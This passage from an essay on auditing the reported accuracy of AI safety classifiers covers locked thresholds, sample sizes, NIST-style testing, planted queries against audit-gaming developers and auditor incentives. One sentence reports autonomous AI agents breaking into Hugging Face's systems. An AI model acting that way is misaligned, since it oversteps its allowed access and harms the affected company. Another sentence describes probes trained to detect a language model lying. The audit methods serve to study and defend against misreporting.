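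Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. In the three medical applications, the 2024 version estimates that the test would catch at least 71% of the simulated errors if researchers reported scores to four decimal places. The share falls with fewer decimals or fewer scores. With 1,000 or more benign items, any FPR reported as a percentage to one decimal place is possible, so that figure can never fail on its own. OpenAI's recall of 96.0% and precision of 73.7% for its topic classifier match its published F1 of 0.834. This suggests that the three figures come from the same evaluation, but doesn't show whether the threshold or test set was a fair choice.

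### AUC values just above round numbers

A researcher can also look for signs of selection across thousands of reports. White, Parsons and colleagues did this for medical models that predict a patient's risk, in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (2023). Researchers often call an AUC "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these cutoffs have no scientific basis. White and colleagues suspected that some researchers reanalyse their data until the AUC passes a cutoff.

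One study extracted 306,888 AUC values, including confidence limits, from about 97,000 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. It then compared the number of values in each interval of 0.01 with a smooth curve. There were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, and the differences added up to thousands of values. The pattern remained in an analysis of only the highest AUC from each abstract.

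A smooth distribution is an assumption, but it is hard to think of a medical reason why models would cluster just above round numbers. Journals could produce the pattern by rejecting papers with lower values. White and colleagues therefore checked *PLOS ONE* separately, because it welcomes negative results, and found a similar pattern, with many more values just above 0.8. This suggests that the pattern comes more from researchers than from editors. It doesn't show whether researchers reanalysed their data until the AUC passed 0.8 or never wrote up models that reached 0.79.

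White and colleagues list ways to raise an AUC, such as removing patients who are hard to predict or trying several random splits of the data. They note that some researchers do these things believing they are standard practice.

The histogram can't show whether a particular AUC of 0.81 is inflated. Suppose 1,100 results fall in an interval where the smooth curve predicts 1,000. Even if all 100 extra results came from reanalysis, the other 1,000 would be legitimate. Anyone who accused a developer of inflating its AUC just because it fell slightly above a round number would probably be wrong.

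There may also be too few published results to run this test on safety classifiers. The number of results in each interval of the histogram varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. A 10% excess therefore reaches two standard deviations only if the interval would otherwise hold at least about 400 results, and the histogram needs many such intervals.

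Bunching in TPRs or FPRs would be much less suspicious than bunching in AUCs. Developers openly set thresholds to meet round targets, such as OpenAI's 95% recall and Anthropic's 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, but changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

### Missing figures

A reader can also check a report for the following omissions. Each makes the published figures harder to judge, but has at least one innocent explanation.

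| Missing | What readers can't judge | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results at low FPRs | Performance at the thresholds a product would use | Earlier papers gave only the AUC, or the classifier is a first filter that runs at a high FPR | TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% |
| Number of benign items | Whether a low FPR rests on one false alarm or hundreds | Oversight, or the volume of traffic is confidential | The number, or a minimum |
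| Confidence interval | Whether a lead over a rival could be luck | The test was so large that the interval is tiny | The interval, or the number of items of each kind |
| The metric used for the previous version | Whether the new version is better | The new metric suits the product better | Both metrics for one version |

A report can cover low FPRs without printing the whole curve. *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026) uses the area under the curve for FPRs from 0 to 10% to focus on the highest-scoring items. Readers need to know the scale, because a perfect classifier scores 0.1 on this metric and random guessing scores 0.005. The example classifier would score about 0.07, which might look poor next to an ordinary AUC.

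When a developer doesn't give the number of benign items, readers can sometimes work out a minimum from the reported FPR. An FPR above zero requires at least one false alarm, so a rate that rounds to 0.05% must come from at least 1,819 items. The number of items strongly affects how precise the estimate is. For a measured FPR of 0.1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56% with 1,000 items and from 0.08% to 0.12% with 100,000.

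Confidence intervals for AUCs can be wide too. *Continuous diagnostic tests*, a textbook chapter, simulates 25 people with a disease and 25 without, and reports an AUC of 0.968 with a 95% interval from about 0.90 to 0.99. A common, simpler formula gives an upper limit of 1.007, which is impossible because an AUC can't exceed 1. White and colleagues found published upper limits above 1 and counted them as mistakes. A reader who finds one should consider whether the formula produced it before suspecting the developer of misreporting.

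A change of metric deserves more attention than a figure a developer has never published, because someone had to choose to make the change. The new metric can still be an improvement, as when OpenAI began testing its two biology monitors together. A developer with a good reason for switching can usually report the old metric one last time, unless the old test no longer works with the new system.

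The checklist would have a very high false-alarm rate if auditors treated it as evidence of wrongdoing. If honest developers left out each of the four items half the time, independently of the others, 94% would fail at least one check. The checklist works better as a list of questions to send to the developer. Auditors could start by asking for the number of benign items, since the developer knows it and readers need it to run the arithmetic test.

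## Audits that fix the threshold before the test

To find out whether a developer picked a flattering threshold or test set, an auditor has to run the classifier on data the developer has never seen, at a threshold the developer can no longer change. Arithmetic on published figures can't show this. Each practice described so far relies either on a choice made after seeing the results or on results that readers never see, so the auditor can design the test to prevent these practices one at a time.

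### Before the test

Before anyone scores the test data, the developer fixes its threshold and records it with a fingerprint of the classifier. A threshold fixed in advance is called a locked threshold, and it stops the developer from searching the results for the threshold with the best F1. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. It should also cover everything else that affects a decision, such as the prompt template, any policy text and the code that combines scores. If the developer tests one version and releases another, the fingerprints won't match.

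A developer worried about attackers can commit to its threshold before the test without revealing it. It hashes the threshold together with a long random number and gives the auditor only the hash. After the test, it shows the auditor both numbers, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, anyone who saw the hash could discover a threshold such as 0.73 by hashing every two-digit value.

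The auditor collects the test items and keeps them secret so that the developer can't choose easy ones or train on them. Items written after the date of the fingerprint are especially useful because they can't have been in the training data. The auditor needs two kinds of benign items: a random sample of real traffic, and harmless requests that look harmful. The auditor should report the FPR separately for each kind, because a combined FPR would depend on the proportion of each in the test.

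Some of the harmful items should be unlike anything the developer is likely to have trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect when a language model was lying. With the most data and access, the probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on other types. A test that contained only the familiar type would not have revealed this drop.

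Both sides should also agree in advance what counts as harmful, whether an item is a message or a whole conversation, and how to count items that the classifier fails to score.

### During and after the test

The auditor tests the same filters, models and settings that users get. This exposes reports that take their security figures from one version of the system and their false-alarm figures from another. Auditors don't always get this access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

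Because the auditor keeps every score, error and timeout, a developer can't drop inconvenient items as "ambiguous" or publish only its best operating points.

The auditor uses these scores to calculate the TPR and FPR at the locked threshold, and then along the rest of the curve. The rates at the locked threshold describe the product's performance, and fixing the threshold prevents anyone from pairing the TPR from one setting with the FPR from another. If those rates are disappointing, the curve shows whether the classifier is weak or is good but has an unsuitable threshold. The curve can also reveal a very low TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, which can occur even when the AUC is high.

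Any change to the fingerprint should trigger a new test, because an update can move the operating point while barely changing the AUC. For small updates, rerunning stored benign items and a few hundred harmful ones may be enough.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose the auditor wants to show that the FPR is below 0.1%. If the true FPR were exactly 0.1%, the chance that none of $n$ independent benign items would be flagged is $0.999^n$. This falls below 5% when

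$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so 2,995 benign items with no false alarms would show an FPR below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

That is the smallest test that could succeed, but even a classifier with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, would probably fail it by flagging at least one of the 2,995 items. A larger test can allow some false alarms and still give the same confidence.

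| False alarms allowed | Benign items needed | Chance that a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The auditor has to choose the row before the test. An auditor who started with 2,995 items and added more after each failure would give the classifier several chances to pass, so the confidence would no longer be 95%.

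Harmful items are harder to collect, but the TPR usually needs less precision. With 300 harmful items and a TPR near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/300}$, or 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about six points either way. Narrowing that to three points either way would take about 1,070 items. If the 300 items covered six topics equally, the interval for each topic's TPR would extend about 14 points either way. That is precise enough to find a topic where the classifier fails badly, but not to rank the topics.

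These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 300 items were ten rewordings each of 30 attacks, and the classifier treated all ten rewordings of an attack alike, the test would be only as informative as one with 30 items, and the uncertainty would be 18 points instead of six.

### A threshold frozen on 45 songs

If a classifier has no deployed threshold to lock, the auditor can choose one by a fixed rule on a separate calibration set. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) did this for four detectors of AI-generated music. Oh divided 828 tracks into 166 for calibration, 83 for validation and 579 for a sealed test, keeping different versions of the same recording in the same set. For each detector, Oh chose the threshold with the highest TPR among those with an FPR of at most 5% on the calibration tracks, then used it unchanged on the sealed test.

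The rule worked as intended, but the calibration set was too small. It contained 45 tracks by human musicians, the equivalent of benign items, so under the rule a detector could flag at most two of them. By the formula for thresholds chosen on test data, a detector that flags two of 45 is expected to flag 3/46 of new tracks, or 6.5%. A public version of the music service Deezer's detector flagged 7.2% of the human-made tracks in the sealed test. The source of the music mattered even more. The same threshold gave an FPR of 2% on tracks from one archive and 21% on tracks collected from the web.

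Another detector, CLAM, gave so many human-made calibration tracks the maximum score that no usable threshold met the false-positive limit. Its frozen threshold was above the maximum score, so it flagged nothing. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 89% of the AI-generated tracks but also flagged 94% of the human-made ones. A developer allowed to choose the threshold after the test could have advertised the 89% and left out the 94%.

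The results also show why auditors should keep tracks that a detector fails to score. The best detector, ArtifactNet, had an FPR of 2.9% on the tracks it scored, but it failed to score 17. When Oh counted every failure as an error, the FPR rose to 13.5% and the TPR stayed the same, which means all 17 were human-made. The true FPR could be anywhere between those two figures, depending on what a product does when its detector fails to score a track. Oh also developed ArtifactNet, so an independent repeat would be worthwhile, and the public scores, failure logs and code make that fairly easy.

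### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run audits with many of these features for years. Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match, between photographs of two different people, corresponds to a false alarm. A false non-match, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, corresponds to a miss.

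Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers using images that developers never see. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs as it did on the developer's machines. The software may not contact any server, and if it tries, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports. Each developer may submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test data. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, still gives that limit for the main tests.

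Developers also can't hide a bad result. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes all results under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw unnoticed only before NIST receives its software. This removes most of the benefit of entering many versions and advertising the best.

NIST compares face recognition developers by their miss rates at the same fixed false-match rates, so no developer can choose a flattering operating point. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) ranked developers by combining miss rates on four kinds of photograph, with the false-match rate set at one in a million for two kinds and one in 100,000 for the other two.

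Fixing the false-match rate, rather than locking the developer's threshold, shows how well the software can perform at that rate but not how a customer's product performs. NIST comes closer to a locked threshold when it studies differences between groups of people. For its *FRTE Demographics* results, it sets one threshold per algorithm, for an overall false-match rate of 0.003%, and then measures the rate in each group. In one analysis, NIST took the threshold from an experiment with police mugshots and applied it unchanged to about three million pairs of different people in each of six groups. At a rate of 0.003%, each group would produce about 90 false matches, enough for a reasonably precise estimate.

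The differences can be large. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives results for one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal rate of about one in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, the actual rate ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on the country. An auditor of a safety classifier could use the same method to check whether its FPR is much higher in some languages or topics than in others.

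The software a developer submits to NIST need not be in any product, so a developer could send a better version than the one it sells. A safety audit should close this gap. Grother also states that the benchmarks are not certification. NIST has an easier job in one respect, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a request is harmful.

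### Yes-or-no answers, scores and logs

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | What the auditor can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | TPR and FPR at the deployed threshold | The rest of the curve |
| Scores | The whole curve, and how many items fall near the threshold | Whether real users get the same threshold |
| Decision logs | Whether the threshold changed over time or between users and topics | The TPR, unless someone labels conversations that the system did not flag |

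An auditor can estimate the most important figures, TPR and FPR at the locked threshold, from a classifier's yes-or-no answers alone. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers to estimate how differently each treated two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's model was reasonably large, while seeing the classifiers' scores and internal activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between groups is a difference between two averages of a classifier's outputs. TPR and FPR are also averages of outputs, so more queries should improve estimates of them more than seeing scores and activations would. An auditor who is refused the scores can therefore make the estimates more precise by running more queries.

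To see the rest of the curve, an auditor needs the developer to supply the scores or repeat the test at several thresholds, because adding more questions won't reveal it. Scores also help an auditor judge how fragile a result is. If a tenth of the benign items score just below the threshold, a small shift in scores after an update could cause many false alarms.

Of the three, only logs cover what happened to real users. If a log includes the classifier's scores, the auditor can check for a single threshold without statistics. Every conversation at or above the threshold should be flagged, and no others. If a flagged conversation has a lower score than an unflagged one, the classifier did not use the same threshold for both. The auditor can also run a sample of logged conversations through the fingerprinted model to check that nobody adjusted the scores for particular customers.

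### Finding thresholds that vary by topic

Many logs contain decisions but no single score, because several models or human reviewers contributed to the decisions. For these logs, Feng and colleagues suggest a test based on monotonicity, meaning that the share of cases flagged should never fall as risk rises.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a case with recorded features $x$ is harmful, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the decision maker flags it. The threshold $S$ may vary from case to case. If the decision maker knows $p(x)$ and flags a case whenever it exceeds the threshold, then

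$$q(x) = \Pr\big(S < p(x)\,\big|\,x\big).$$

If $S$ varies independently of the features, the right-hand side depends on $x$ only through $p(x)$, and it can't fall as $p(x)$ rises. An auditor can estimate $p$ from the true labels and $q$ from the decisions, then plot $q$ against $p$. If the curve falls anywhere, the threshold must depend on the features.

In an invented example, a system flags biology conversations at a risk of 20% but cybersecurity conversations only at 80%.

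| Estimated risk | Biology conversations | Cybersecurity conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 500, none flagged | 500, none flagged | 0% |
| 20% to 40% | 900, all flagged | 100, none flagged | 90% |
| 40% to 80% | 100, all flagged | 900, none flagged | 10% |
| Above 80% | 100, all flagged | 900, all flagged | 100% |

The share falls from 90% to 10% as the risk rises, which reveals the two thresholds even to an auditor who didn't think to split the log by topic.

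However, the test can miss such differences. If each row had equal numbers from both topics, the shares would be 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%, which never fall. Only a fall is informative, though Feng and colleagues write as though monotonicity would settle whether thresholds depend on features. The formula also implies that, with one rule for everybody, cases with equal risk should have the same chance of being flagged whatever their topic. An auditor with a particular topic in mind should therefore compare flag rates at equal risk, which is a stronger check.

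Feng and colleagues tried their test on the Chinese pregnancy data. They picked two doctors, with 1,307 and 2,254 patients, one with results above the machine's ROC curve and the other with results below it. For each doctor, they fitted a polynomial of degree five or less to the relation between $p$ and $q$. Neither curve rose throughout, nor did the curve for all doctors combined.

This is suggestive at best, because they ran no formal test, and a fifth-degree polynomial can easily bend downwards where there are few cases. An auditor could test the dip by fitting the closest curve that never falls, simulating decisions from it many times, and checking how often chance alone produces a dip as large as the observed one.

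Hidden information can also make the share of users flagged fall as average risk rises, even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose reviewers can see account histories that are missing from the log, and they flag anyone whose risk exceeds 30%. In one topic the average risk is 10%, but the histories show that a fifth of the users have a risk of 50% and the rest have none. In another topic everyone's risk is 12%. Reviewers flag 20% of the users in the first topic and nobody in the second, although the second has the higher average risk. The same problem affects the doctor whose results were above the machine's curve, who probably had information that the machine lacked.

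Mistakes in the auditor's risk estimates could have the same effect, for example if the auditor's model overrates the danger of biology questions. A log that spans a change of threshold could too, if the mix of topics changed at the same time. In the pregnancy data, researchers knew every outcome, whether or not the doctor had called the pregnancy risky. A developer usually reviews only the conversations that its system flagged, so to estimate $p$ the auditor also has to label a sample of unflagged conversations.

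A real difference in thresholds isn't evidence of misconduct, but it means the developer should report a separate operating point for each topic.

### When the developer behaves differently under audit

Everything so far assumes that the developer gives the auditor the same answers it gives users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where a company apparently did not. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer fraudulent advertisements than they would have otherwise.

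A dishonest developer may need to change very few answers to mislead an audit. Godinot and colleagues show that in a fairness audit with 400 queries, split equally between two groups, flipping two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. Safety audits are just as vulnerable. If a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 10,000 benign items, the developer can cut its measured FPR from 0.2% to 0.1% by changing ten answers.

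One defence is to plant items for which the auditor already knows the live product's answer, perhaps from using it through an ordinary account. Fifty such items chosen at random would have only a 5% chance of including one of the ten changed answers. Benign items that the live product has wrongly flagged work far better, because the developer has to change half of those answers to halve its FPR. If the auditor knows five of the 20, the chance that none of the five is changed is under 2%. At an FPR of 0.2%, finding five would take about 2,500 ordinary queries. The auditor should repeat each flagged query a few times, because some systems give varying answers to borderline items, and that variation could look like cheating.

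This works only if the developer can't recognize the planted items. Sending queries gradually, mixed with other traffic, also helps. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before it has to answer any.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test inside a larger set. The developer labels, say, 2,000 items and commits to its answers. The auditor then looks up 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the developer from learning which answers the auditor reads. A lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers.

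By their calculations, this often roughly doubles the chance that planted items will expose a cheat. That is probably too optimistic. Their theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough to pass reliably, but they treat it as the minimum, and fewer might be enough. Detection also depends on the share of answers changed. That share rises because a developer that can't see the sample needs a safety margin against an unlucky draw, not just because the set is larger. The developer could still label all 2,000 items with a better classifier than the one it sells.

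Access to scores might help detect tampering. In another simulation by Goyal and colleagues, a developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not tell real responses from substitutes (AUC about 0.50). Seeing the score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing all the internal layers added about another 0.11. The classifiers had only five input features, so the gains may not be the same size for language models, but yes-or-no answers would be no more revealing there.

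A developer could also answer honestly and then change the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) defines an audit as *manipulation-proof* if every model consistent with the answers already given has nearly the same value on the metric the auditor measured. A few thousand answers are unlikely to constrain a large model that tightly. The fingerprint is a more practical safeguard if someone can check which model is running.

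NIST avoids much of the problem by running the software itself. An auditor could do the same with a small, self-contained classifier. A probe that reads the activations of the developer's main model is harder to test this way, because the auditor would need that model too.

A developer could keep its model secret and still use secure hardware to confirm that the fingerprinted version produced the scores. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which code it ran. The auditor would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

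Zero-knowledge proofs replace that trust with mathematics by letting a developer prove, without revealing a model, that it produced a particular result. Godinot and colleagues describe several such systems for audits, including one that certifies a model's fairness on the data it receives after deployment. However, the developer must take an active part, and the proofs can require a lot of computation.

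Both methods prove that a calculation was correct, but not that the test was a good one. An FPR measured on recipes and holiday plans would be misleading even with a valid proof. A proof about the audit also doesn't show which model serves customers, unless the developer provides proofs for live traffic too.

### Leaks, labels, costs and ageing data

Developers may object that an auditor could leak the threshold. The auditor can limit this risk by publishing only the two error rates and an unlabelled curve. The auditor can also measure the deployed operating point without learning the threshold. If the threshold leaks, the developer can change it, and the auditor can calculate the new error rates from the saved scores.

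Disputed labels are a more serious problem, because at low FPRs a handful of them can change the result. Suppose a classifier flags 15 of 10,000 benign items, and the developer argues that five of them are really harmful. If the developer is right, the FPR falls from 0.15% to 0.10%. The auditor can publish both figures, and can ask reviewers to judge the disputed items mixed with unflagged ones, without telling them which were flagged. Label errors have affected even NIST's tests on photographs. When NIST replaced its mugshot collection in 2019, Grother and colleagues reported substantially lower miss rates, because the new set had fewer identity errors.

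The audit costs less than you might expect from the sample sizes. The flag rate in real traffic is close to the FPR, so the auditor can read only the few conversations that the classifier flags instead of labeling all 16,960. User privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money, since somebody has to store and read real conversations. Harmful items cost more, especially in fields such as biology where only experts can write and label them. If each took an expert half an hour, 300 items would take 150 hours, which is a lot for a student project but very little for a company that sells the classifier to banks or uses it to guard against weapons.

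Test data also age, because attackers invent new methods and old items leak or become familiar. An auditor can keep half of the items from one test to the next and replace the rest, using the old half to compare versions fairly and the new half to measure performance on current attacks. If the classifier does much better on the old half, the developer may have tuned it to those items, or the newer attacks may be harder. With 150 harmful items in each half and a TPR near 50%, only a gap of more than about 11 points would be distinguishable from chance. The auditor can publish retired items so that outsiders can check the labels, unless an item would itself help someone cause harm.

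## Rules, penalties and who pays the auditor

A developer whose classifier performs poorly at some operating point gains by omitting that result, as long as some readers don't treat the omission as a sign of poor performance. The simplest way to remove that gain is to stop letting the developer decide what to report.

### A fixed format for results

Fishman and Hagerty showed that less choice can make disclosure more informative. This supports a rule that specifies, before anyone has seen the results, which figures must be reported. For a safety classifier, a short form would be enough. The next table shows how the example classifier's developer might fill it in after testing 1,000 harmful items, 100,000 benign items from real traffic, and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful, whose scores average 1 instead of 0.

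| Setting | Harmful items flagged, of 1,000 | Ordinary benign items flagged, of 100,000 | Hard benign items flagged, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 0.1% on ordinary items | 222 | 100 | 92 |
| FPR of 1% on ordinary items | 500 | 1,000 | 462 |
| Deployed threshold | 569 | 1,566 | 622 |

Readers can use these counts to calculate error rates, confidence intervals, or the precision at whatever prevalence they expect. The first two rows allow fair comparisons between classifiers, and the third describes the product. Only the last column shows that a classifier that flags 1.6% of ordinary traffic also flags 12% of the requests that chemists and novelists might send.

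The developer should also state who chose the test items, when it fixed the threshold, and how many other versions of the classifier and test sets it scored. It could lie about any of these, but regulators can punish a false statement more easily than an omission.

A fixed format suits some uses badly. The earlier classifier with $b = 2$ makes a good first filter, but the first two rows would show TPRs of only 0.6% and 16%. A service that returns only yes-or-no answers can fill in only the third row. Developers may also tune their classifiers to do well at exactly the two FPRs on the form. Letting developers add rows but not drop any would solve the first problem and ease the others. A developer worried about attackers could give the third row to an auditor in confidence.

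### When it pays to gamble on a test

If a customer or regulator goes further and requires classifiers to pass a test, a developer that knows its classifier is poor may still take the test and hope to pass by luck. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is profitable, using drug trials as an example. In the example, a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones are approved. A company that runs a trial of an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

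A developer gains nothing on average by submitting a classifier it expects to fail if the chance of a lucky pass, multiplied by the value of a pass, is no more than the cost of the test. A test with the usual 5% false-pass rate therefore deters such submissions only if a pass is worth at most 20 times what the test costs the developer.

The audit described earlier, with 2,995 benign items and no false alarms allowed, passes a classifier with an FPR of exactly 0.1% about 5% of the time. If the audit costs the developer $100,000 and a pass brings $5 million in profit, the developer of that classifier gains $150,000 on average by entering. The auditor could remove the gain by cutting the chance of a lucky pass to 2%, which takes about 3,900 benign items, or the entry fee could be raised.

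The same calculation suggests that regulators should be careful when they relax a standard. Bates and colleagues estimate that with trials costing $50 million and approval worth $10 billion, a company would lose $44 million on average by testing a placebo under a rule that requires two successful trials. If one success in two trials were enough, the company would gain $444 million.

Developers can also test repeatedly and stop when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts for this situation. Their measure of evidence works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes no profit on average if the classifier is substandard. However long the developer keeps testing a substandard classifier, the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, and for $100 it is at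 most one in 100.

With an entry fee of $100,000, a customer could therefore offer business worth $1 million in profit when the evidence reaches 20, and a further $5 million when it reaches 100. A developer with a substandard classifier would earn at most $50,000 on average from each offer, so, unlike with an ordinary test, it could not expect to profit by stopping when the results happened to look good.

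### A menu of two tests

Developers usually know more about their classifiers than an auditor does, and an auditor can learn some of what they know by letting them choose between tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how to design a menu of tests, each with a fee and a reward, so that a developer's best choice depends on how good it believes its classifier to be.

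In a hypothetical example, a classifier meets the standard if its TPR is at least 50% at an FPR of 1%, and certification is worth $1 million in profit. Based on their own tests, a confident developer estimates a 20% chance that its classifier is substandard, and a doubtful developer estimates a 60% chance. The auditor offers both developers the same two tests.

| Test | Fee | Good classifiers that pass | Substandard classifiers that pass |
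|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $420,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Strict | $200,000 | 59% | 1% |

The confident developer has a 74% chance of passing the lenient test (80% of 90% plus 20% of 10%). That chance is worth $740,000, which leaves $320,000 after the fee. The other expected profits are calculated the same way.

| Developer | Profit from lenient test | Profit from strict test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
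| Confident | $320,000 | $274,000 | Lenient |
| Doubtful | $0 | $42,000 | Strict |
| Certain that its classifier is substandard | −$320,000 | −$190,000 | Neither |

The menu works because leniency is worth more to a developer with a good classifier. Taking the lenient test instead of the strict one is worth $266,000 to the confident developer and $178,000 to the doubtful one. If the lenient test's fee is higher by an amount between those two figures, the confident developer will choose the lenient test and the doubtful one will choose the strict test. About 3% of the certified classifiers in each group would then be substandard. If doubtful developers took the lenient test, 14% of their certified classifiers would be substandard. If everyone had to take the strict test, 41% of good classifiers would fail, including those of confident developers.

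The example assumes that developers maximize expected profit and can't tamper with the test. The auditor also has to know how confident the two types of developer are, how often good and substandard classifiers pass, and how much a pass is worth. An error in the last figure can lead a developer to choose the wrong test. If certification were worth $1.5 million, for example, the doubtful developer would wrongly choose the lenient test, expecting $210,000 from it and $163,000 from the strict one. Certification is probably worth far more to a large AI company than to a start-up, so one menu may not suit both.

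Shi and colleagues find that when the market sets the reward, as it does here, a menu can separate developers only where loosening the test helps good classifiers more than substandard ones. In the example, loosening the test raises the pass rate by 31 percentage points for good classifiers and by nine for substandard ones. This advantage disappears once a test is very lenient, so a menu can't offer extremely easy tests to the most confident developers.

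Even with a single test, a developer's decision to enter is evidence of its confidence in its classifier. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, calculate the highest probability a developer could assign to its classifier falling short of the standard and still find the test worthwhile. For the strict test above, that probability is 67%. Risk-averse developers would need to be more confident, and a $200,000 fee might deter a small company even if its classifier is good.

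Shi and colleagues illustrate their menus with numerical examples, but it is unknown how real companies would respond to them. An auditor who can demand the developer's internal test results has little need for a menu, which would be most useful to a customer who can set purchase terms but has no right to inspect the developer's records.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These tests need an honest auditor, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to change this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

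The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. For the other 233 plants, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
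- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement. Plants responded to the reforms by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group.

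Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency. They also have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year.

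Audits of safety classifiers have the same conflict of interest when developers hire the auditor. It can also affect independent comparisons, such as the one Artificial Analysis published in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models it tested. Rechecking would be easier for classifiers than for factories, because emissions change from day to day, while a second auditor can run the same fingerprinted model on the saved items and should get almost exactly the same scores. Checking with new items is less precise. With 300 harmful items in each test and a TPR near 50%, two honest auditors' results could differ by eight percentage points by chance.

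Other parts of the scheme would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar plants, but only a few organisations can test safeguards against biological weapons, and few companies build the most capable models. If there were 20 audits a year, a 20% recheck would cover four, too few to rank auditors by accuracy. An auditor with central funding might also be lenient with a developer that could later offer it consulting work or a job.

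The plants had reason to fear the results, because Gujarat's regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity. Accurate audits of safety classifiers would probably change less if nobody acted on them. But an auditor of these classifiers who can't lose income by reporting a bad result should still have less reason to hide one.

If central funding isn't available, a developer can at least pay the full fee before the test and agree that the auditor will publish whatever it finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general in which credit-rating agencies accepted upfront payment. Paying upfront protects the auditor's current fee, but an unfavorable report could still lose it future work, so a customer or regulator should still choose the auditor.

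### The FTC's cases on accuracy claims

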